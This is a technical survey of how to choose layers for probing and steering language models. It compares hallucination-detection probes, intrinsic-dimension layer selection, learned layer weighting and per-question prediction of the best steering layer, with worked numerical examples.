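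Later layers can also overwrite information. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* gives an example from ResNet18, an image classifier that is not a transformer. The researchers selected 100 photographs that the network tended to misclassify when they were absent from its training data, but grouped with their true class from an early layer when they were present. A probe at layer 4 classified each photograph by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar internal representations. It was right for 98% of the photographs, while the network's final output was right for only 25%.

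These are extreme cases, and the selection favoured images whose true class shows up in early layers. The true class may also still be readable in the last hidden layer when the final output is wrong. In language models, the decline is usually milder. In *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of false answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached their highest AUROC, 0.877, around layer 20 of 28, and gradually got worse in later layers.

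Later layers can make information harder to read without erasing it. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 2 units along *w*, and each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 from unrelated variation. The AUROC is then 0.92. If later layers add enough unrelated variation to double the standard deviation, the AUROC falls to 0.76, although the means are still 2 units apart.

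The third problem is that a layer can represent the same property along different directions for different inputs. In an invented example, true statements shift the hidden state by +*u* for questions about people and by −*u* for questions about dates, and false statements shift it the opposite way. If 80% of the questions are about people, a linear probe along *u* gets an AUROC of 0.80 even without noise, and it scores false statements above true ones on questions about dates. Another layer might represent truth along the same direction for both groups.

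The evidence for this in real models is mixed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted, before GPT-OSS-20B began to answer, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. When they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network, which can combine directions nonlinearly, still reached 0.76. This suggests that much of the information was present in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. On coding problems at high effort, however, the linear probe scored higher than the network, 0.69 against 0.64.

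### How far the best probing layer moves

Most of the direct evidence comes from detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the following best layers for a small neural network probe:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 14 | 15 | 17 |
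| Mistral | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen | 19 | 25 | 21 |

The best layer differs by three layers between datasets in Llama and Mistral, and by six in Qwen. On a fourth, synthetic dataset, the best layers were 28, 20 and 18, but several late layers tied at an AUROC of 1.000, so the choice among them was arbitrary.

The best layer to probe can come later in larger models. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the median best layer across datasets was 19 of 28 for Qwen3 0.6B, 25 of 36 for Qwen3 8B, and either 53 or 57 of 64 for Qwen3 32B, depending on which token the probe read. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found less variation across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer in each was at 56% to 70% of the model's depth.

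Some of the variation in the best layer between datasets is probably noise. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) randomly split the same 444 programming tasks into training and test sets 50 times, each time using only the training set to choose a layer from 29 to 36. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times. The model and dataset stayed the same throughout, so the best layer could easily seem to differ between two datasets just because they contain different examples.

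### The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, propose a way to choose the layer without training a probe at each one. They found the best layer in the middle of the network, but its exact position varied substantially between datasets and models. Their rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of hidden states varies locally.

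To estimate it at one layer, they take the hidden states of many inputs and find the distances from each one to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and to its second nearest, *r*₂. If the points are spread evenly enough locally in *D* dimensions, the ratio *μ* = *r*₂/*r*₁ follows

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-D}, \qquad m \ge 1$$

Taking logarithms gives −ln *P*(*μ* > *m*) = *D* ln *m*, so *D* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the measured ratios. The median ratio is 2<sup>1/*D*</sup>, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty, so in high dimensions the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

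Wang and colleagues observed that intrinsic dimension often has one peak in the middle layers and another, usually higher, near the output. They suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one reflects surface details needed to predict the next word. Their rule, called FEPoID, therefore looks for the first peak that isn't just a small bump on the way up:

1. Find every layer whose intrinsic dimension is higher than that of both its neighbours.
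2. Starting with the earliest, look ahead *w* layers, or to the last layer if that comes first. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step from the next layer to the end of this window and ends above the peak.
3. Choose the earliest peak that remains, or the earliest of all if none remains.

In an invented example with *w* = 3, layers 1 to 10 have dimensions of 8, 12, 11, 13, 15, 18, 16, 14, 17 and 21. The rule discards the peak at layer 2 because the dimension then rises from 11 to 15 over layers 3 to 5. It keeps the peak at layer 6 because the dimension falls immediately afterwards. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would select layer 10 instead.

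Wang and colleagues mostly used *w* = 7. The table shows the AUROC of the resulting probes, averaged over five question-answering datasets. The probes read the last token of either the whole response or its first sentence. Curvature measures how sharply hidden states change direction from one token to the next.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, last token | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first sentence | Mistral-7B-Instruct, last token | Mistral-7B-Instruct, first sentence |
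|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.864 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |

FEPoID is clearly better than taking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. But the ordinary method of training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss comes within 0.01 of it in every column. Differences on single datasets can be larger. With Llama and the last token, FEPoID was 0.021 better on SQuAD and 0.035 worse on TriviaQA. FEPoID had a larger advantage in detecting false summaries, where for Mistral its average AUROC was 0.771, against 0.712 for the ordinary method.

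For Llama, the choice of token mattered far more than the choice between good layers. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself. Probing at the end of the first sentence raised the AUROC by 0.15.

FEPoID took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, compared with 30 seconds for validation loss. It also needs no labels, but training the final probe still requires them. The saving is therefore modest unless the probes take a lot of compute to train.

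FEPoID can't choose a layer for a single input, because it measures how a whole set of hidden states is spread out.

### Reading the whole path through the layers

Damirchi and colleagues avoid choosing a layer. Their method, TaT, passes the additions *d* from every layer and token one by one to an LSTM, a small network that processes sequences. The LSTM then classifies a proposed answer as correct or incorrect. They also trained linear probes at different layers on three datasets. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for some of the layers, numbered backwards from the last.

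| Training data | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 66.5 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | **71.9** | 71.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 69.7 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 69.8 | **73.8** | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 57.8 | 64.0 | **69.2** | 67.1 |

Two of the three datasets have the same best layer, and using it for ARC-Easy as well would lower accuracy by only 1.9 points, though Damirchi and colleagues call the variation substantial. Accuracy also jumps between neighbouring layers. On OpenBookQA, it is 66.4% at the tenth layer from the end and 57.8% at the eleventh, which looks more like unstable training than a real difference between the layers.

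The layer 16 figures match those that Damirchi and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, which are averages over nine test datasets. The table therefore seems to show which layer gives the probe that transfers best for each training set, not which layer is best for each kind of question.

After training on ARC-Challenge, TaT averaged 79.3% on the eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe at the middle layer. More than half of this lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which TaT reached 96.9%. That score is hard to explain, since TaT reached only 85.1% when it was trained on BoolQ itself. Without BoolQ, TaT averages 76.8% and the probe 72.6%.

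To see what the extra layers contribute, Damirchi and colleagues also gave the LSTM only the final token, at every layer. The LSTM then averaged 73.7% on the other datasets, 3.2 points more than the linear probe. When it was trained on ARC-Easy, the gain was 5.1 points, nearly as much as from using all the tokens. Some of the improvement could come from the LSTM being more flexible than a linear probe.

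### Learning to combine layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the probe learn how to weight the layers. They first combine the tokens within each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into a summary vector *v*<sub>ℓ</sub>. In their simpler version, a learned vector *u* then determines the weight of each layer:

$$\alpha_{\ell} = \frac{e^{\tanh(u\cdot v_{\ell})}}{\sum_j e^{\tanh(u\cdot v_j)}}, \qquad v = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_{\ell}v_{\ell}$$

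A linear classifier reads the combined vector *v*. The vector *u* is the same for every input, but the summaries differ, so the layer weights change with the input. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, with 28 layers and the input embeddings no layer can get more than *e*/(*e* + 28/*e*), or about 21%, of the weight, so the probe always uses a mixture of layers.

On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labeled for toxicity, this probe had an F1 score of 80.5, compared with 73.5 for a probe that combined tokens and layers by a fixed rule. F1 combines the share of toxic prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A larger version using self-attention reached 84.5. Meyoyan and Del Corro later reported that their findings also held for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

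These comparisons don't show that combining layers is more accurate than using one well-chosen layer. The closest test uses SentriLlama, an earlier method that cuts off Llama-3.2-3B at a selected layer and trains a classifier there. SentriLlama was slightly more accurate than the self-attention probe on two sentiment datasets, with 95.8% against 95.2% on IMDB and 95.9% against 95.4% on SST-2. On a dataset with several emotions, the self-attention probe was more accurate, with 87.7% against 82.2%. The methods also combine tokens differently, so the layers may not explain these differences.

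### Evidence from single inputs

Nearly all these results concern differences between datasets or models. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) mention variation between individual samples, but only in which token contains the answer. Their measurements compare models. On questions about films, the best position for Mistral-7B was the first answer token at layer 14. Using this position for Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B lowered AUROC by about 7 points compared with each model's best position.

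Meyoyan and Del Corro's probe calculates its layer weights for each prompt, so the weights can vary between inputs. Among correctly classified prompts, they were spread over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts and concentrated on layers 27 and 28 for non-toxic ones. But when the probe made a mistake, the weights resembled those of the class it predicted, not the true class. The weights could therefore be part of how the probe reaches its decision, and they don't show that a separate probe at layer 17 would classify toxic prompts better than one at layer 28.

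Prediction depth, the layer at which a model's prediction settles, is measured for each input. However, the main evidence comes from image classifiers, and the prediction can settle on a wrong answer. A probe for deception or toxicity needs the layer where that property is readable, which may be quite different from the layer where the prediction settles.

Measuring the best probing layer for one input is difficult. AUROC compares positive and negative examples, so it can't be computed for a single input. Counting an input as readable if any layer's probe gets it right doesn't work either, because some layer will often be right by luck. If 32 probes each had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right for more than 99.9% of inputs.

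A better test would be to train two sets of probes on separate halves of the training data. One could use the first set to find inputs where the probe at the fixed layer is wrong but a probe at another layer is right, then check whether the second set gives the same pattern. If it does, the difference between layers is probably real for those inputs. None of these studies reports such a test.

### Reading published results

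A probe that finds nothing at one layer doesn't show that the information is absent from the model. The researcher should try other layers, other tokens and at least one nonlinear probe, and check that the probe could have found a signal. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* makes this last check by adding an artificial answer signal to the hidden states. The probe identified the answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. A null result from this probe is therefore good evidence against a strong signal in the tested direction, but not against a weak signal or one in another direction.

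A probe with a good average score can also do badly on a particular group of inputs. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* describes a probe that uses layers 23 and 24 to predict whether a model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model. But among wrong answers, the probe predicted success 81% of the time when one step had made recovery very unlikely, compared with 47% when the model could still have recovered.

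Changing the layer may not be the right response. The first probe usually scored the unrecoverable attempts higher than the recoverable ones (AUROC 0.76). A second probe, trained differently on the same layers, tended to rank them the other way round (AUROC 0.40). The hidden states at the fixed layer evidently contained information that the first probe didn't use. Reporting error rates for each known group would reveal such problems, and comparing those rates across layers would show whether depth is responsible.

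A third problem is choosing the layer on the same data used to report its score, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The effect can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the highest accuracy among 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. The difference would probably be larger with more layers or fewer test examples.

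*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports the layer with the highest AUROC on its held-out test set. It explains that this AUROC measures the strongest readable signal, not how well a procedure for choosing layers would perform. Someone who wants to use the probe needs to know how well the procedure performs. Bajwa and Poesio keep their test sets out of the choice by cross-validating on the training data and taking the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

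### Costs and risks of the remedies

The table compares the main options. The gains come from different models and baselines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Trained weights | Extra time in use | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen on held-out data | A few thousand | Very little | Baseline for the next row |
| Average of probes at several good layers | A few thousand per layer | Very little | 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC over the best single layer |
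| Learned layer weights (Meyoyan and Del Corro) | 100,000 | 4.5 ms on top of 26.4 | 7.0 F1 points over a fixed combination |
| Self-attention over tokens and layers (Meyoyan and Del Corro) | 35 million | 13.8 ms on top of 26.4 | 11.0 F1 points over a fixed combination |
| LSTM over all tokens and layers (Damirchi and colleagues) | 4.8 million | 10.5 ms on top of 64 | 8.8 points on other datasets, or 4.2 without BoolQ |
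| One layer per input | A few thousand per layer | Depends on the rule | Not tested in these studies |

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) selects several layers by cross-validation and averages over them. The average beat any individual layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but by less than 0.01, as we would expect if neighbouring layers contain mostly the same information. Averaging takes little compute and adds little risk of overfitting, so it is worth including despite the small gain.

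Larger probes can use more complicated patterns, but they can also memorise their training data. The probes in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) and Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ACT-ViT read all the layers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested ACT-ViT on several answers to each question. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.876 when answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.854 when they couldn't. It fell to 0.785 when right answers were compared only with wrong answers to the same question. Part of the original score therefore probably came from recognising which questions the model tends to get wrong. A single-layer probe could do this too, so any comparison between single-layer and all-layer probes should keep all answers to a question together,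 in either the training data or the test data.

A probe with more weights can transfer better than a smaller one. Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention probe scored 11.6 F1 points lower on ToxicChat when trained on another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, than when trained on ToxicChat itself. The same change in training data lowered the score of the fixed combination, which has only about 3,000 weights, by 20.2 points.

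Choosing a layer for each input would require a probe at every candidate layer, scores that are comparable across layers, and a rule for picking a layer. QCTS and VAQ choose the layer by attention, but the hidden state may be easier to probe several layers later. Using the most confident probe would favour layers whose probes are overconfident. The added complexity would be worthwhile only if a fixed-layer probe repeatedly got the same inputs wrong, a probe at another layer got them right, and a learned combination of layers couldn't correct those errors.

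## Steering experiments in text models

Steering can identify the best layer for a single input, which a probe's AUROC can't do. Researchers steer a model at each layer in turn on the same question and measure how much its answer shifts. Gadgil and colleagues did this with text-only models, and their results are the most direct evidence that the best layer can differ between inputs even when there is no image to attend to.

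### Contrastive activation addition and steerability

Their main steering method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues applied to Llama 2. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the hidden states at the answers that match and oppose the target behaviour in *N* training pairs, the steering vector for layer ℓ is their average difference:

$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+,\ell} - h_i^{-,\ell}\right)$$

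Each layer has its own vector, which is the same for every input. Gadgil and colleagues also tested Learn to Steer (L2S), in which a small network predicts a separate vector for each input.

To measure the effect on one question, they add *αv* to the hidden state of the last token and record how strongly the model prefers the target answer *y*⁺ to the other answer *y*⁻:

$$m(\alpha) = \log p(y^{+}) - \log p(y^{-})$$

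They repeat this for seven values of *α* from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the question's steerability at that layer. Because the seven values are evenly spaced around zero, the slope is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{\alpha} \alpha\, m(\alpha)}{\sum_{\alpha} \alpha^2}$$

A steerability of 1 means that raising *α* by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7. A negative steerability means that steering pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

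### A four-token model with two best layers

Gadgil and colleagues first prove that the best layer can differ between inputs by constructing a tiny model with a vocabulary of four tokens. Layer 1 represents each token by two numbers, *a* and *b*: (1, −32) for token 1, (1, 16) for token 2, (0, −8) for token 3 and (0, 16) for token 4. Layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero. A third layer computes logits, from which a formula gives a score for the target behaviour. In terms of *a* and *b* after layer 2, the score works out as

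$$u = 2a - 1 - c(b)$$

The cost *c* rises from 0 to 3 as *b* goes from 0 to 4, and stays at 3 until *b* reaches 12. It then falls steadily, to 0 at *b* = 16 and −3 at *b* = 20.

The positive examples for CAA are half token 1 and half token 2, and the negative examples are three quarters token 3 and one quarter token 4. The resulting steering vectors are (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

| Input | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
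|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | **3** | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | **6** |
| Token 3 | −1 | **1** | −2 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −2 | **4** |

Both vectors raise *a* by 1, which adds 2 points, but they push *b* in opposite directions. For tokens 1 and 3, *b* is already negative at layer 1, so lowering it further has no effect because layer 2 then sets it to zero. Steering them at layer 2 instead raises *b* from 0 to 4 and subtracts 3 points. For tokens 2 and 4, *b* is 16. Lowering it to 10 subtracts 3 points, and raising it to 20 adds 3.

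A sweep would choose layer 2 because its average score is 2, compared with 0.5 for layer 1. But tokens 1 and 3 score worse with steering at layer 2 than with no steering.

Gadgil and colleagues chose the example's numbers to produce this effect, so the example proves that it can happen but not how often it does. The example also depends on the cost *c* being nonlinear. If the score were a linear function of the logits, one layer would be best for all four tokens. In their experiments with real models, the score *m* is the difference between two logits, so it is linear in them. The best layer can still vary because real models have many nonlinear steps between the steered layer and the logits, but whether it does has to be measured.

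### How far the best steering layer moves

The measurements cover 13 datasets, each with 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour, such as narcissism or willingness to accept a new goal. The models are Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with 40. For each behaviour, the fixed layer is the one with the highest average steerability.

The best layer for each question was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Using the best layer for every question raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, but these are oracle gains and therefore upper bounds.

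Each behaviour has its own fixed layer, so these gains can't come from differences between behaviours. This makes the comparison cleaner than the pruning tests in QCTS, where one fixed layer was used for several benchmarks. However, the exact layer often matters little. The second-best and third-best layers for each question also beat the fixed layer on average, though the fourth-best did not.

### Predicting the layer from the prompt

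Finding the oracle layer requires knowing the target answer, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a predictor called W2S for each behaviour. An OpenAI embedding model turns the prompt into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network uses this vector to predict the best layer. They trained the network on 400 questions labelled with their oracle layers, then used another 100 for validation and the remaining 500 for testing. The table also includes Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers.

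| Model and steering method | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Steerable questions, fixed layer | Steerable questions, W2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, L2S | 2.098 | 2.363 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, L2S | 1.888 | 2.071 | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, CAA | 0.229 | 0.985 | 52.4% | 78.2% |
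| Qwen3-32B, L2S | 0.873 | 0.982 | 77.5% | 79.5% |

With CAA, the predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama-2-7B, roughly a third of the oracle gain, and by 12% in Qwen-1.5-14B, roughly a seventh of the oracle gain. The increase was much larger in Qwen3-32B, but CAA at a fixed layer hardly worked in that model. With L2S, which works better at a fixed layer, the gain in Qwen3-32B was 12%.

These gains are good evidence that part of the variation is real. Random errors in the layer sweep would affect the training labels, but they wouldn't help a predictor find better layers for new questions. The predictor may still rely on superficial features of the prompt instead of its meaning.

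Higher steerability isn't always an improvement. If the model's response is roughly linear, making the vector at the fixed layer 19% longer would also make the slope 19% steeper. The share of steerable questions, meaning those with a positive slope, is more informative because a longer vector can't reverse a push in the wrong direction. W2S reduced the share of questions that weren't steerable from 24.6% to 15.4% in Llama-2-7B with CAA, but only from 16.7% to 14.6% in Qwen-1.5-14B.

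Gadgil and colleagues improved steerability further by changing the training labels. For each training question, they took the three best layers and used as the label whichever was most often the best layer across the dataset. This is another way to combine a noisy measurement for each question with an average over the dataset. It raised steerability with CAA to 1.538 in Llama-2-7B and 1.745 in Qwen-1.5-14B.

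The predictor also worked when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it did or didn't have the behaviour. Across four such changes, W2S raised steerability with CAA by 14% to 47% in Llama-2-7B and by 12% to 29% in Qwen-1.5-14B. This is a mild test of generalisation, because the underlying datasets and behaviours stayed the same.

For full-sentence answers about truthfulness and safety, Gadgil and colleagues measured how steering changed the probabilities of two prewritten answers. W2S usually helped here too, but average steerability can rise a lot even when steering works on only slightly more questions. With L2S in Llama-2-7B, average steerability for truthfulness rose from 0.886 to 3.175, while the share of steerable questions rose only from 69.1% to 71.1%.

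### Predicting several layers at once

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended the idea to several layers in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. Their predictor learns the relative effects of all layers on each training question, not just which layer is best. They tested it on six traits with yes-or-no questions. The table shows the average probability of the target answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with steering at one layer.

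| Choice of layer | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.6% |
| Best fixed layer for each trait | 85.3% |
| Layer predicted for each question | 87.0% |
| Best layer for each question, target answer known | 87.5% |

The predictor achieves about three quarters of the gain possible from choosing a layer for each question, but that is only 1.7 points, compared with 7.7 points from steering at the best fixed layer. In the other model, Aya-Expanse-8B, scores at the predicted and fixed layers differed by no more than 0.2 points.

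The advantage was much larger with three layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predicted layers reached about 94%. The three fixed layers with the highest individual averages reached 82%, less than the best single layer. LayerNavigator, an earlier method that chooses fixed layers based on the geometry of their hidden states, reached 86%.

Much of this advantage may come from the answer words. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that where the fixed layers hurt questions with the target answer "no", they helped those with the target answer "yes". They conclude that the steering vectors still favour one of the two words. A classifier using the same prompt embeddings predicted the target answer with an AUROC of at least 0.949 for every trait. The layer predictor could therefore have learned to use "yes"-favouring layers for one group and "no"-favouring layers for the other.

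To test for this, they compared each question's best layers with those of another question that had the same target answer. A question's own layers did better for all six traits in both models. This is expected, because a question's best layers are by definition the ones that scored highest on it. A stronger test would be to choose one fixed set of layers for "yes" questions and another for "no" questions, and see whether the predictor still does better.

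When Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated their measurements, the selected layers changed for 3.0% of the questions where steering had room to help, only because of small rounding differences in the computation. They also used one prompt template per model, so the effect of different wording is unknown.

Layer selection also seems unable to correct the model's answers to some questions. The model strongly preferred the wrong answer on 206 test questions, and on 155 of them it kept that answer under every method tested, including a search that used the known answer to find the best three layers.

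### One layer per behaviour or task

Other recent work still chooses one layer for each behaviour. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied CAA to seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj scanned all layers with *α* at −1 and 1, then tested nine layers around the best one at more values of *α*. In Llama 2, the chosen layer was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the chosen layers were between 17 and 19.

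The average change in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on new ones. So, on average, a layer chosen for each behaviour works about as well on new questions of the same kind. Raj doesn't choose layers for individual questions, so the results don't conflict with W2S.

Raj also explains why the same *α* can have different meanings at different layers. If the steering vectors at a layer have an average length of *m*<sub>ℓ</sub> and the hidden states one of *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>, the relative strength of the change is

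$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_{\ell}}{r_{\ell}}$$

With *α* = 1, a vector of length 5 changes a hidden state of length 50 by 10%, but a hidden state of length 200 by only 2.5%. Gadgil and colleagues compare layers at the same values of *α*, so a layer may perform best partly because its vector is long relative to its hidden states. With CAA, this can't fully explain why the best layer differs between questions, because all questions share the same vectors.

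Two-choice results also don't always carry over to free text. When Raj had a language model rate written answers, steering towards and away from sycophancy worked as intended. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale, so steering away from hallucination made it slightly worse. Choosing a layer that gives better two-choice scores might therefore not improve what a model writes.

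*TopoSteer*, by Nguyen and colleagues, chooses layers for each task without steering the model first. It rescales each hidden-state dimension to have the same spread at every layer, then takes the difference between the two hidden states for each pair of training examples. It treats these differences as points and computes the length of their minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects them all. It chooses the layers with the longest trees.

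The tree is longer when the pairs differ more from one another. Moving all the points by the same amount doesn't change its length, so its length doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues prove that increasing the variation within each class lengthens the tree and makes the classes harder to separate, so the two criteria can rank layers in opposite orders. The evidence that longer trees mean better steering is only experimental, and it is mixed.

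They compared *TopoSteer* with Nelwan and Wicaksono's predictor on five models, averaging over one, two and three steered layers. The predictor reached 81.25% and *TopoSteer* 78.90%, but a version of *TopoSteer* that uses only the directions of the differences reached 81.50%. The predictor beats this version in four of the five models, by 0.9 to 3.5 points, but trails it by 7.8 points in Qwen2.5-3B. This comparison slightly favours *TopoSteer* because we are picking the better of its two versions after seeing the scores. Even so, choosing layers per question has no clear overall advantage here over a good choice per task.

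### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

It would be convenient to choose the steering layer with a probe, because a probe can be tested without steering the model. But a probe needs a direction in which the classes differ, whereas steering needs a direction that later layers respond to. For small *α*, the effect on question *i* is approximately

$$m_i(\alpha) \approx m_i(0) + \alpha\, v^{\ell}\cdot g_i^{\ell}$$

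where the gradient *g* says how much the preference *m* changes for a small change in each dimension of the hidden state. A property can be easy to read at a layer even if the gradient along its direction is close to zero. The gradient also depends on the question, so the best steering layer can vary between questions even though they share the same vectors.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that chooses the layer where the two classes are easiest to separate along the steering vector. With one steered layer, it raised the average probability of the target answer from 75.3% to 76.5%, about the same as choosing a random layer from the middle third of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the probability from 64.3% to 61.1%.

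*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, sound and images. Emotions were easiest to read at the last of its 28 layers, but steering towards joy there had no more effect than adding a random vector. The headline figure, that steering was 26 times as effective elsewhere, compares four layers steered together with the last layer alone. Steering only layer 18 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.152, compared with 0.021 at the last layer. The experiment used only 30 prompts, so even the effect at layer 18 is uncertain.

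The layer where a probe peaks can also mean little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In every model, the average AUROC at a layer they chose in advance, a little before the middle, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. When many layers are nearly tied, the best layer for probing could be far from the best layer for steering just by chance.

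Sadeghi and Becker's main finding is that the best direction for probing differs from the best direction for steering, even at the same layer. Suppose that two classes differ by one unit in each of two independent dimensions, but examples within a class have a variance of 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first dimension nine times as much weight because the second is noisier. The CAA vector is the difference between the class means, so it gives both the same weight. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the CAA vector than the best probing direction was.

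Probing and steering can work best at the same depth. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two models with the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, probes worked best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. In the other, both worked best in the same layers, and steering had a much larger effect at layers 8 to 10 than at layers 5 to 7.
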